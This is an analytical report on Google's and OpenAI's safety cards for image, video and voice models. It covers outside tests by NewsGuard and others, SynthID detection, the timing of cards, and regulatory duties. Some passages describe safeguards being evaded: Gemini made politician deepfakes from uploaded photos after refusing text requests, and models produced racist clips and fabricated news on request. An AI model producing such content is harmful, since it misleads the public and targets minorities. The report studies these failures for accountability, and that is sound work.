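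Google also explains its reasoning about Veo more fully than OpenAI explains most of its verdicts. The Veo 3 report claims that cinematic footage makes a bad ransom video, and readers can disagree with that. OpenAI says only that its results "indicate" that the Images 2.5 models are below two thresholds, without giving the scores or the thresholds. Its two image cards from 2026 also have no bias results, so OpenAI has become less informative about bias since 2025.

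For Veo 2, Google let outside groups design their own tests and write their own reports. OpenAI seems to have given outside testers less freedom with Sora 2 and GPT-4o's image generator, since it chose their topics. For the text version of GPT-4o, however, METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, ran their own tests. Both companies decided what to publish about the outside testers' work.

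### Releases with a thin card or none

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a card for every release. The Images 2.0 card links to a safety document for GPT-4o's image generator, but to a product announcement for ChatGPT Images 1.5, the version in between. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Images 1.5 had no card. If it didn't, OpenAI released a new image model with no public safety results, which is worse than publishing a short card, as Google did for Veo 3.1 Lite.

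More recently, OpenAI has also published cards for small updates. By late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed separate cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, whereas Google's index lists only the latest version of a revised card.

### The limits of a company's own test set

In all of these documents, OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the prompts and usually built the automated grader. A score of 99% is therefore hard to compare with other scores, including OpenAI's own earlier ones.

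Images 2.0 is the clearest example of a model's results differing between cards. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of the standard model's outputs were unsafe images that got past the safeguards. In September, when OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for Images 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. The prompts were probably harder or the grader stricter, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change. Comparing the April result for Images 2.0 with the September result for Sunburst would make the new model look worse, but it did better than Images 2.0 in the September card, which tests both on the same prompts.

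The way a company picks its prompts can also favor one model. OpenAI built its test from real recordings, focusing on conversations in which the old voice models gave less than ideal responses. If two equally safe models each fail in 10% of conversations, mostly different ones, and a company tests both on the first model's failures, the first will score close to 0% and the second close to 90%. OpenAI's set can't have been that extreme, because the old model scored as high as 0.96 on it, but the bias is in GPT-Live's favor. That makes it more worrying that GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model on emotional reliance.

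A test also becomes easier once the developer has learned from it. OpenAI used red-teaming findings to adjust Sora 2's filters, and it evaluated those filters on prompts from red teaming. It doesn't say whether it kept some prompts aside for the final test. If it used the same prompts for both, the filters will probably do worse against new attempts to evade them than they did in the test. Google's procedure is better here, at least on paper, because its assurance team keeps its test data away from the developers.

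Finally, the scores depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to make pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to prevent with DALL·E, and it also allowed more kinds of violent images. There are reasonable arguments for this, such as making room for satire and education. But a picture of a president that violated the old rules could count as safe under the new ones, so a company can improve its safety score just by relaxing its rules.

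## What outsiders found when they tested the released models

Journalists and watchdog groups test the released products with their own prompts and their own definitions of harm. They have obtained convincing fake news images from Nano Banana Pro (the product name for Gemini 3 Pro Image) and false radio reports from Gemini Live. They have also found racist clips on TikTok that seem to come from Veo 3. These results cast serious doubt on Google's safeguards but contradict little in the model cards, mainly because Google claims so little in them.

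### What one bad output can prove

Google's claim of "low violation rates" for Veo 2 is about how often Veo 2's outputs broke Google's rules on Google's prompts. A single forbidden video shows that the safeguards can fail, which Google never denied. To refute the claim, a tester would need to measure the violation rate over a known set of prompts, using Google's rules and the same filters. AssurAI, the Korean dataset, comes closer to this than most outside work, but its scores for Veo 2's outputs use its own scale.

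The number of prompts also matters. A tester would need about 300 prompts without a single failure to be reasonably sure that the true failure rate was below 1%. Small tests are much better at detecting high failure rates. If all 30 prompts in a test produced forbidden videos, the true rate for prompts of that kind would very likely be above 90%.

Videos collected from social media don't show how often Veo's safeguards fail, because nobody outside Google knows how many attempts the safeguards stopped. If people tried 100,000 times to make hateful clips and Veo blocked 99% of the attempts, there would still be 1,000 clips, enough for a damning article.

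### Racist clips on TikTok

On 1 July 2025, six weeks after Google released Veo 3, the US media watchdog Media Matters published *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*. The article describes dozens of TikTok videos, most of them anti-Black. Others target Asians, Jews and immigrants. In the most popular one, with 14.2 million views, a white police officer spots a Black person and opens fire.

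Media Matters says only that the videos were "seemingly" made with Veo 3. Each ran for at most eight seconds, Veo's limit at the time, or combined several clips of that length. Each also had at least one other sign, such as a Veo label in the corner, a related hashtag, or visible AI errors. Some of these signs would fit other video generators too. The article doesn't include the users' prompts or any response from Google.

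In the Veo 3 card, Google DeepMind says it mitigated "specific issues" with content safety before launch, and hate speech was among the areas it tested. If Veo made these clips, the mitigations were incomplete. One clip is not clearly the model's failure, though. It shows monkeys running wild in a restaurant, and the on-screen text makes it racist by presenting the scene as an average Waffle House in Atlanta. Google's classifier checks the prompt and the video together, so it can't catch a caption that a user adds afterwards. The police video is a clearer failure, because the officer's own words make it hateful.

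Media Matters points out that hateful messages don't have to look real to reinforce racist beliefs. Veo's small visual errors therefore don't prevent this harm, though Google also found them somewhat reassuring because they help people recognize a fake.

The problem continued well after the summer. In late December, Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) described more viral videos of this kind and named Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora as apps that can easily make them.

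### Were Veo's deepfakes worse than those from dedicated tools?

Outsiders have not yet tested Google's claim about how Veo compares with dedicated tools at producing realistic results from photographs. A tester would have to give Veo and several of those tools the same photographs, then ask viewers which results looked real. The available reports instead examine whether Veo's fakes are good enough to fool people. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) covers what the model can produce, while two other reports describe how viewers reacted to clips in circulation.

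In June 2025, an eight-second clip of a TV reporter in Mexico City went viral. Behind her, a motorcyclist appears to fall into a rain-filled pothole. Annie Lab's fact check *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) found that people took it for real news despite the Veo logo in the corner. 404 Media describes a similar case, a TikTok video with 146,000 views about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington. It also had a visible Veo mark, but 404 Media's reporter had to scroll past many approving comments to find any that called it fake.

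These clips are fake news reports and, as far as the articles show, not deepfakes of real people. They are more relevant to Google's claim in the Veo 3 technical report that the model is "generally prone to small hallucinations that mark videos as clearly fake". That may well be true of the typical clip, but someone who wants to deceive people can make many clips and post only the best. If one clip in 20 has no obvious errors, a user who makes 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one such clip. Google's finding about average quality is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe from this kind of misuse.

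Gemini Omni Flash seems to have made convincing deepfakes easier. PetaPixel's *Google’s New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* (2026) reports on a test by Allison Johnson of The Verge, whose deepfake, apparently of herself, fooled her husband. He had seen her almost every day for a decade, so he was much harder to fool than a stranger on social media. This is only one clip and one viewer, and Johnson called her results overall a "mixed bag". In one clip, her child's stuffed animal suddenly changed direction while skydiving. But she found Omni much more consistent than Veo had been five months earlier, so Google's comparison of Veo 3 with dedicated tools shouldn't reassure anyone about Omni.

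### Thirty false claims, thirty images

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested Nano Banana Pro with short prompts based on 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025 (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and the rest were split evenly among health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East and major brands.

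The model made a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt. The images included a Russian passport for Volodymyr Zelensky, a CNN broadcast reporting that vaccines cause autism, and a graph showing that measles infections protect against cancer. The model complied with all nine prompts that involved public figures.

In three cases, the model also added details that made the image more believable. For a fake MSNBC broadcast, for example, it included a real presenter whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. For a fake post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it supplied her name.

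Even with only 30 prompts, this is strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro rarely refused requests of this kind. It doesn't show that Google's card was wrong, because the card has no content safety results and its list of forbidden content doesn't mention misinformation in general. The closest item is a ban on medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, and a fake news broadcast about vaccines doesn't clearly count as advice. Google DeepMind also reports in the card that the parent model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached no Critical Capability Level, but NewsGuard tested nothing that would cast doubt on this.

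Much of the result may therefore reflect what Google chose to allow. According to Chomnalez and Rubinson, Google had no publicly stated policy of blocking images of public figures in Nano Banana Pro. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) likewise found few safeguards against recreating someone's likeness. By contrast, Midjourney, another image generator, blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The Columbia Journalism Review calls the major platforms' restrictions a "patchwork". Google does forbid users to mislead people about elections or health, though the rule's effect depends on enforcement.

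The card gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, at least nine months before these claims spread, so Google could argue that the model couldn't be expected to identify them as false. But the model can also search the web, and Google had search switched on in its quality tests. Chomnalez and Rubinson think the model searched for the Cracker Barrel executive's name, although the name could have been in its training data. If it did search, it used the results to make the hoax more convincing rather than to check whether the claim was true.

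Nano Banana Pro scored higher than its competitors on Google's test of factual accuracy in educational images. That test presumably covers users who want correct information. NewsGuard tested what happens when users want false information, and Google could publish both results side by side.

When NewsGuard asked Google to comment, Google requested the images but didn't respond to them.

NewsGuard had tested OpenAI's Sora 2 two months earlier. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report in *OpenAI’s Sora* that the model made videos for 16 of 20 false claims. The claims were different, so the results don't reliably rank the two models. Published safety scores don't allow a comparison either, because none of OpenAI's scores for Sora 2 covered false news reports.

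### False claims in Gemini Live's voice

In February 2026, NewsGuard tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, used three prompts for each claim, which makes this test more informative than the one on images. The table gives the number of times each assistant repeated the false claim:

| Prompt | Gemini Live | ChatGPT Voice | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
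| Asks whether the claim is true | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Assumes it is true and asks for details | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Asks for a script that presents it as fact | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All prompts | 14 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The opening paragraph of NewsGuard's article swaps the figures for Gemini and ChatGPT on the third kind of prompt. The counts here follow the chart in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, and they add up to NewsGuard's totals.

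The three prompts roughly match the two risks Google describes for its video models: deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests. Gemini Live was much worse at resisting deliberate misuse. For example, it produced a radio segment claiming that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort. But the four failures on leading questions may matter more to ordinary users, because people who already half believe a rumor often ask about it that way.

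The percentages are rough because there were only 20 prompts of each kind. Gemini's true failure rate on requests for a script could be from about 26% to 66%, and its result differed from ChatGPT's by a single prompt. Gemini also repeated claims from foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 prompts, but false health claims in only 1 of 15. Google's rule on medical advice could explain that difference, but so could chance. The rule evidently didn't stop Nano Banana Pro from illustrating all five false health claims in the earlier test.

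Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, had a perfect score, which shows that a voice model can avoid these failures. Amazon credits its partnerships with news organizations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. NewsGuard tested only false claims and counted an assistant as successful if it corrected the claim or declined to answer, so an assistant that refused to discuss the news at all would also have had a perfect score. Testing 20 true but surprising claims as well would have shown whether Alexa+ was well informed or just cautious.

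Blachez and colleagues don't name the model behind Gemini Live. It was probably a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live a month later. Either way, there was no published safety result for speech to compare with theirs. Google didn't respond to two requests for comment.

### Model failures and filter failures

NewsGuard tested the Gemini app, where a request passes through both the model and the product's filters. A forbidden picture shows that neither blocked the request, but when the app refuses, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

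The difference matters because companies can change filters quickly, without retraining the model. In a September 2025 example involving Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* found that Gemini refused written requests for fake pictures of politicians but briefly made them from a photograph. The model could produce such pictures, so the protection came from a safeguard that worked for written requests but not for photographs, a gap that tests using only text prompts would have missed.

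Google measured Veo's violation rates with filters on, so outsiders can fairly check those claims by testing the finished product. But to find out which part of the product failed, they would have to run the same prompts with the filters off, as OpenAI did for some of its image models. Outsiders can rarely do that unless the developer gives them access.

Filters can also block too much. Digital Camera World quotes one anonymous Reddit user who complained that Omni's "censorship is crazy tight". The tests above all looked for harmful outputs, and none measured how often Google's products refuse harmless requests.

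Results from a product also go out of date. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, because companies adjust their models and more accurate reporting on the false claims becomes available. A user's location, subscription and earlier conversations can also affect the results. NewsGuard's two audits of Google's products predate Nano Banana 2.1 and the Gemini 3.8 audio models, so they are evidence about Google's record, not its current models.

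### How reliable is SynthID?

In the Omni card, Google DeepMind says it uses SynthID "to clearly verify AI-generated content". For this to work, the watermark has to survive whatever happens to the file, the detector has to find it, and the app has to report the result correctly. Outside tests have found problems mostly with how the app reports the result.

Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found in July that Gemini could mix up SynthID results for different files within one chat, so a user could get the wrong answer even if the watermark itself worked. Google said it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and a retest by Lead Stories appeared to confirm this.

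Errors like this are possible because people get the result from a chatbot. When someone uploads a video, Gemini scans the sound and picture for SynthID and then, according to Google, uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. That reasoning is unreliable when there is no watermark. NewsGuard gave three chatbots 20 fake videos made with Sora, which doesn't use Google's watermark, and found that only Gemini recognized every video as AI-generated when Sora's logo was visible. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) gives failure rates of 78% to 95% for the three chatbots without the logo. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that most chatbots it asked said an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real.

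If Gemini finds a SynthID watermark, that is useful evidence that Google's AI made or edited the file. If it doesn't, the file could still come from another company's model, and an answer from Gemini that the file looks real is not a good reason to believe it is.

There is much less outside evidence on whether SynthID survives editing. Annie Lab reported that the pothole video contained the watermark. If Annie Lab detected it in a copy from social media, rather than inferring it from the logo, SynthID had survived at least one upload. That would be encouraging, but one file can't establish a detection rate. None of these reports measured how often the detector works after ordinary changes such as cropping, compression or screen recording.

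A proper test would take several hundred watermarked files and as many real ones, make the same ordinary changes to both, and count the errors in each group. Missed watermarks would let fakes pass. False alarms could be worse in some cases, because a politician could use one to dismiss authentic footage. Google said in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content, so a detector that missed even 0.1% of them would miss 20 million.

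Access to the detector is also limited. Google has a verification portal that would let journalists and media professionals avoid the chatbot, but according to Lead Stories, they still had to join a waiting list in July 2026. Everyone else has to ask Gemini or use the checks Google has been adding to Chrome and Search. The people who believed the Veo clips on TikTok had missed even the visible logo.

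## When the cards appeared and what Google had undertaken to publish

Google published most of its media model cards within about a week of releasing the model, often on the same day. The clearest exception is Veo 2, whose card came more than three months after the model. Missing cards are a bigger problem than late ones, because several models never got a card of their own and Google has dropped others from its index. Google also has to publish less than readers might expect, because its broadest promise, made to the White House in 2023, is voluntary, and under the laws passed since then, most of the safety detail goes to regulators.

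### Release dates and card dates

The table gives each model's first release of any kind and the earliest known date of its card.

| Model | First release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | December 2024 | 11 April 2025 | More than three months |
| Imagen 4 | 20 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | None |
| Veo 3 | 20 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 | Three days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | 26 September 2025 or earlier | Unclear |
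| Veo 3.1 | 15 October 2025 | No card of its own | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | None |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | By 2 April 2026 | 8 April 2026 | At least six days |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | None |

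The dates for Veo 2 and Veo 3.1 come from *Veo (text-to-video model)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, and the months for the first two Gemini image models come from *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026). The 26 September date for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is only the date of the shared card's latest revision. Google may have added the image model to the card in August and revised the card again a month later, in which case the card was on time.

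Of the 2026 models in the table, only Veo 3.1 Lite had a late card. Google Cloud lists a preview from 2 April, six days before the card. Google's launch post, *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, is undated, but it describes a price cut on 7 April as still to come, so it also predates the card.

Google often releases a model in stages. A preview is an early version for developers that Google may still change. General availability means Google considers the model ready for regular business use. Imagen 4 went through both stages after its launch. People could use it in the Gemini apps, Slides and Docs from 20 May, according to Android Authority's *Google's upgraded image generator finally spells things right* (2025). The paid preview for developers followed on 24 June (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025, *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API*), and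 general availability on 15 August (Fortin and Odoom, 2025, *Announcing Imagen 4 Fast*).

The Imagen 4 card was therefore public almost three months before general availability. But the label "preview" is a poor guide to how many people can use a model, since Imagen 4 had been in Google's consumer apps for a month before the developer preview began. The first public release is the better date to measure from, because a model's outputs can harm people from then on.

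### Models without a card of their own

The most important gap is Veo 3.1, which has no entry in Google DeepMind's index. Even if the January 2026 revision of the Veo 3 card covers it, that revision came 90 days after Veo 3.1's release. Unless Google had revised the card earlier to cover it, people used the model for three months without a card that described it.

Google also released faster, cheaper or more precise variants after it had published the card for the main model. Imagen 4 Ultra, which follows prompts more closely, came out with the June preview, and Imagen 4 Fast followed in August. The index still dates the Imagen 4 card to 20 May 2025, and the card mentions neither variant. Google Cloud dates the preview of Veo 3 Fast to 7 July 2025 and its general availability to 29 July. The original Veo 3 card is from May, so it doesn't mention Veo 3 Fast either.

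A full card for every variant would be excessive, but Google could at least have published a one-sentence safety comparison, as it later did for Veo 3.1 Lite.

The native-audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash is a similar case. In December, Google announced in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that the audio model was generally available on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, but didn't revise the general model's card for the release.

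Google's previous list of model cards, which is undated, includes Veo 2 and Imagen 3, but the current index does not. Google notes in the index that it used to host its cards at the old address. The index still includes Gemini 1.0 and the first Gemma models, so age doesn't explain why the two cards are missing. Google may have dropped them when it moved the collection, or removed them because newer models had replaced Veo 2 and Imagen 3.

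Leaving the Imagen 3 and Veo 2 cards out of the index doesn't delete them, but it makes them harder to find. Imagen 3 is Google's safety baseline for Imagen 4, and the Veo 2 card mentions outside evaluations.

### Revisions without a change log

The index has a single column for the "published or updated date", and every date in it is labelled "Updated", even the Imagen 4 card's, which is the day Google first published it. The index therefore doesn't show whether Google has revised a card, or how many times.

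None of the media cards discussed here has a change log, so only someone who kept the June version of the Gemini 3.5 Audio card can see what Google edited in August 2026. The closest thing to a log is a footnote in Google DeepMind's June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where Google says it updated the model's name throughout to reflect its general availability, but not whether it changed anything else.

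A change log wouldn't take much work. The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the date it was first published, the date it was updated, and one sentence on what changed (more companies had signed). If Google did the same for its model cards and kept links to old versions, readers could check whether it had removed a safety finding or a warning.

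### What Google has to publish

Two sets of voluntary commitments and two laws could apply to these models:

| Source | Veo and Imagen | Gemini image and audio models | What must be public | What may go only to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Covered, on the most natural reading | Major releases covered | Safety tests, limitations, effects on bias, results of adversarial testing | Nothing specified for each model |
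| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Probably not covered | Covered only if as capable as the most advanced models | The company's general approach to safety | Details too sensitive to publish |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Probably covered | Covered as versions of a Gemini model | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation and full safety reports |
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Probably not covered | Possibly covered as modified frontier models | Basic facts and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Serious incidents and risks from internal use |

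The assessments of which models fall within each scope are interpretations, since no regulator appears to have ruled on any of these models.

### The White House commitments

Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits most of them to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists the models that made up that frontier, including GPT-4 and, "in the case of image generation, DALL-E 2".

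The mention of DALL-E 2 shows that the companies meant to include image generators and to compare them with other image generators. Imagen 4 is easily more powerful than DALL-E 2. The text names no video model, but the same logic would cover Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are much better than any video generator the public could use in mid-2023. If Veo were excluded because it can't write an essay and so isn't "overall" more powerful than GPT-4, every image generator would be excluded too, and there would have been no reason to name DALL-E 2.

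It's less clear whether the frontier stays at its 2023 level or moves as companies release better models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's analysis, reads the clause as covering models more powerful than those already released at the time. On that reading, the clause covers practically every model in this comparison, but if the frontier moves, it excludes a cheaper variant such as Veo 3.1 Lite. The reporting commitment also applies only to "significant" releases, which gives Google another reason to leave out small variants.

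For each significant release, the companies promised a report with four kinds of content. Three of Google's cards compare with that promise as follows:

| Promised content | Imagen 4, May 2025 | Veo 3, May 2025 | Omni Flash, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations conducted | Types of test listed | Types of test listed, some findings | Types of test listed |
| Important limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
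| Effects on fairness and bias | Test named, no findings | Skew towards lighter skin reported | Only a note on varied training captions |
| Results of adversarial testing | None from red teaming | Violations found, no details | None |

The Veo 3 card meets the commitment reasonably well, especially together with its technical report, since the commitment doesn't require everything to be in one document. The Imagen 4 and Omni Flash cards fall short on the last two items. Google may have published the missing results elsewhere, but neither card links to such a report.

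The commitments allow companies to withhold results from tests of dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible. This would justify omitting the details of a weapons test, but it is hard to see how it could justify omitting the share of an image model's pictures that show people with dark skin.

The companies also promised internal and external red teaming, drawing on independent experts, for all major releases within scope. In the Imagen 4 card, Google describes only internal teams and participants recruited inside the company. Google therefore didn't keep this promise, unless it used outsiders and left them out of the card.

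Google probably tested Veo, a video generator, for self-replication because the commitments list it as an area for red teaming. The listed areas also include biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, and societal risks such as bias. Google's headings for Veo 2 and Veo 3 match this list closely. If Google was working from the list, its inclusion of categories that seem strange for a video generator is a sign that it took the commitments seriously in 2025.

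Google has done more than it promised on watermarks. The companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar labels for generated audio and video, and tools for checking them, but exempted content that people can easily recognize as AI-generated, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Google DeepMind says it watermarks all audio from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live anyway.

The text sets no deadline for the reports, so the late Veo 2 card didn't clearly break a commitment. It also sets no penalties.

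### Seoul and the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, agreed to a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. These apply to "frontier AI", which Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models.

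Veo and Imagen don't fit this definition, since each makes only one kind of output. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can do many things, but Google describes it as less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it probably doesn't match the most advanced models. It's unclear whether Gemini Omni Flash qualifies, as it is under Google's own framework.

Even for models within scope, the Seoul text doesn't require a model card. According to the UK government, the companies committed to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". They can meet this commitment by publishing a policy such as the Frontier Safety Framework and explaining how they follow it. They can also share sensitive details with governments instead of the public.

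The best-known dispute over a late Google card concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that Google released on 25 March 2025. Google published its card on 16 April. In between, Google product director Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company hadn't published a card because the release was "experimental", meant to gather feedback before a full launch. TIME later reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

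Releasing an experimental model without a model card is reasonable if only a few testers have access. This is much harder to justify when anyone can sign up, because the model can do the same harm whatever its label. Google still seems to exempt experimental models. Its index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which a footnote says "was released as an experimental model only".

The delay was about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than four times as long for Veo 2. Google may have seen the first release of Veo 2 as limited too. Its practice has since improved, at least for media models. It published the 2026 card for Veo 3.1 Lite while that model was still in preview.

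Outside assessments of AI companies have also focused on general models. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored each company on one flagship model. Google's was a version of Gemini, so its score does not cover the documentation for Veo or Imagen.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count models that generate language as text or audio as general-purpose, along with models that turn text into images or video. The Commission's reasoning is that a model that can draw almost anything is useful for many different tasks.

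The guidelines also use a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Google's cards describe its chips but not how much computation went into training, so outsiders can't check whether Veo or Imagen exceeds the threshold. Both probably do, because it is low for a leading developer's main model. The guidelines exempt models that pass the threshold but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

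That exception probably does not cover Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, because Google based it on Gemini 3 Pro. Under the guidelines, further work by the same developer after the main training run normally counts as part of the same model. The same applies to Flash Live and the Gemini image models. European law therefore accepts, at least for documentation, something close to Google's practice of referring readers to the parent model's card.

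The Act requires developers to publish very little of this documentation. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. Developers must also safety-test models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Google has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. Under the code, the developer sends the full safety report on such a model to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

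Google seems to have adapted its cards to these rules. The Google DeepMind card for Veo 3.1 Lite describes the model as available to "downstream providers", the Act's term for businesses that build on a model, and as needing no particular hardware or software. It also has entries for distribution and acceptable use. The Code of Practice's documentation form covers all of these, while the Google DeepMind card for Veo 3 from May 2025, before the rules applied, has none of them. This would explain why the cards have gained entries on distribution while losing safety findings, because the form calls for far more information about how a model works and who can use it than about how often it breaks content rules.

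The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the EU market before then have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline would cover Imagen 4 and the original Veo 3 if Google offered them in the EU before 2 August 2025.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the threshold in the EU guidelines. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output". Veo and Imagen probably fail this test, because they can only make videos or images. Google also probably didn't use enough computation to train them to reach the threshold.

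The law is more likely to cover the Gemini variants. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. If Gemini 3 Pro is a frontier model, Flash Live may well be a substantially modified version, since it can generate speech and Gemini 3 Pro can't. The report must also state which kinds of output the model produces.

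Large developers such as Google must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The Flash Live card's section on Google's Frontier Safety Framework arguably provides the summary, and the card came out on launch day, as the law would require. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Copied voices, deepfakes and biased pictures would almost never qualify. Some information goes only to the state, including reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally.

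The narrow scope of both laws affects whether Google's 2023 promise still stands. The companies said they intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Google could argue that the EU and California have now passed such regulations. That argument has some force for a general Gemini model but is weak for Veo and Imagen. Neither law requires Google to publish what it found when it tested those models for bias or tried to make them break the rules, so if the 2023 commitments have lapsed, nothing has replaced that part of them.
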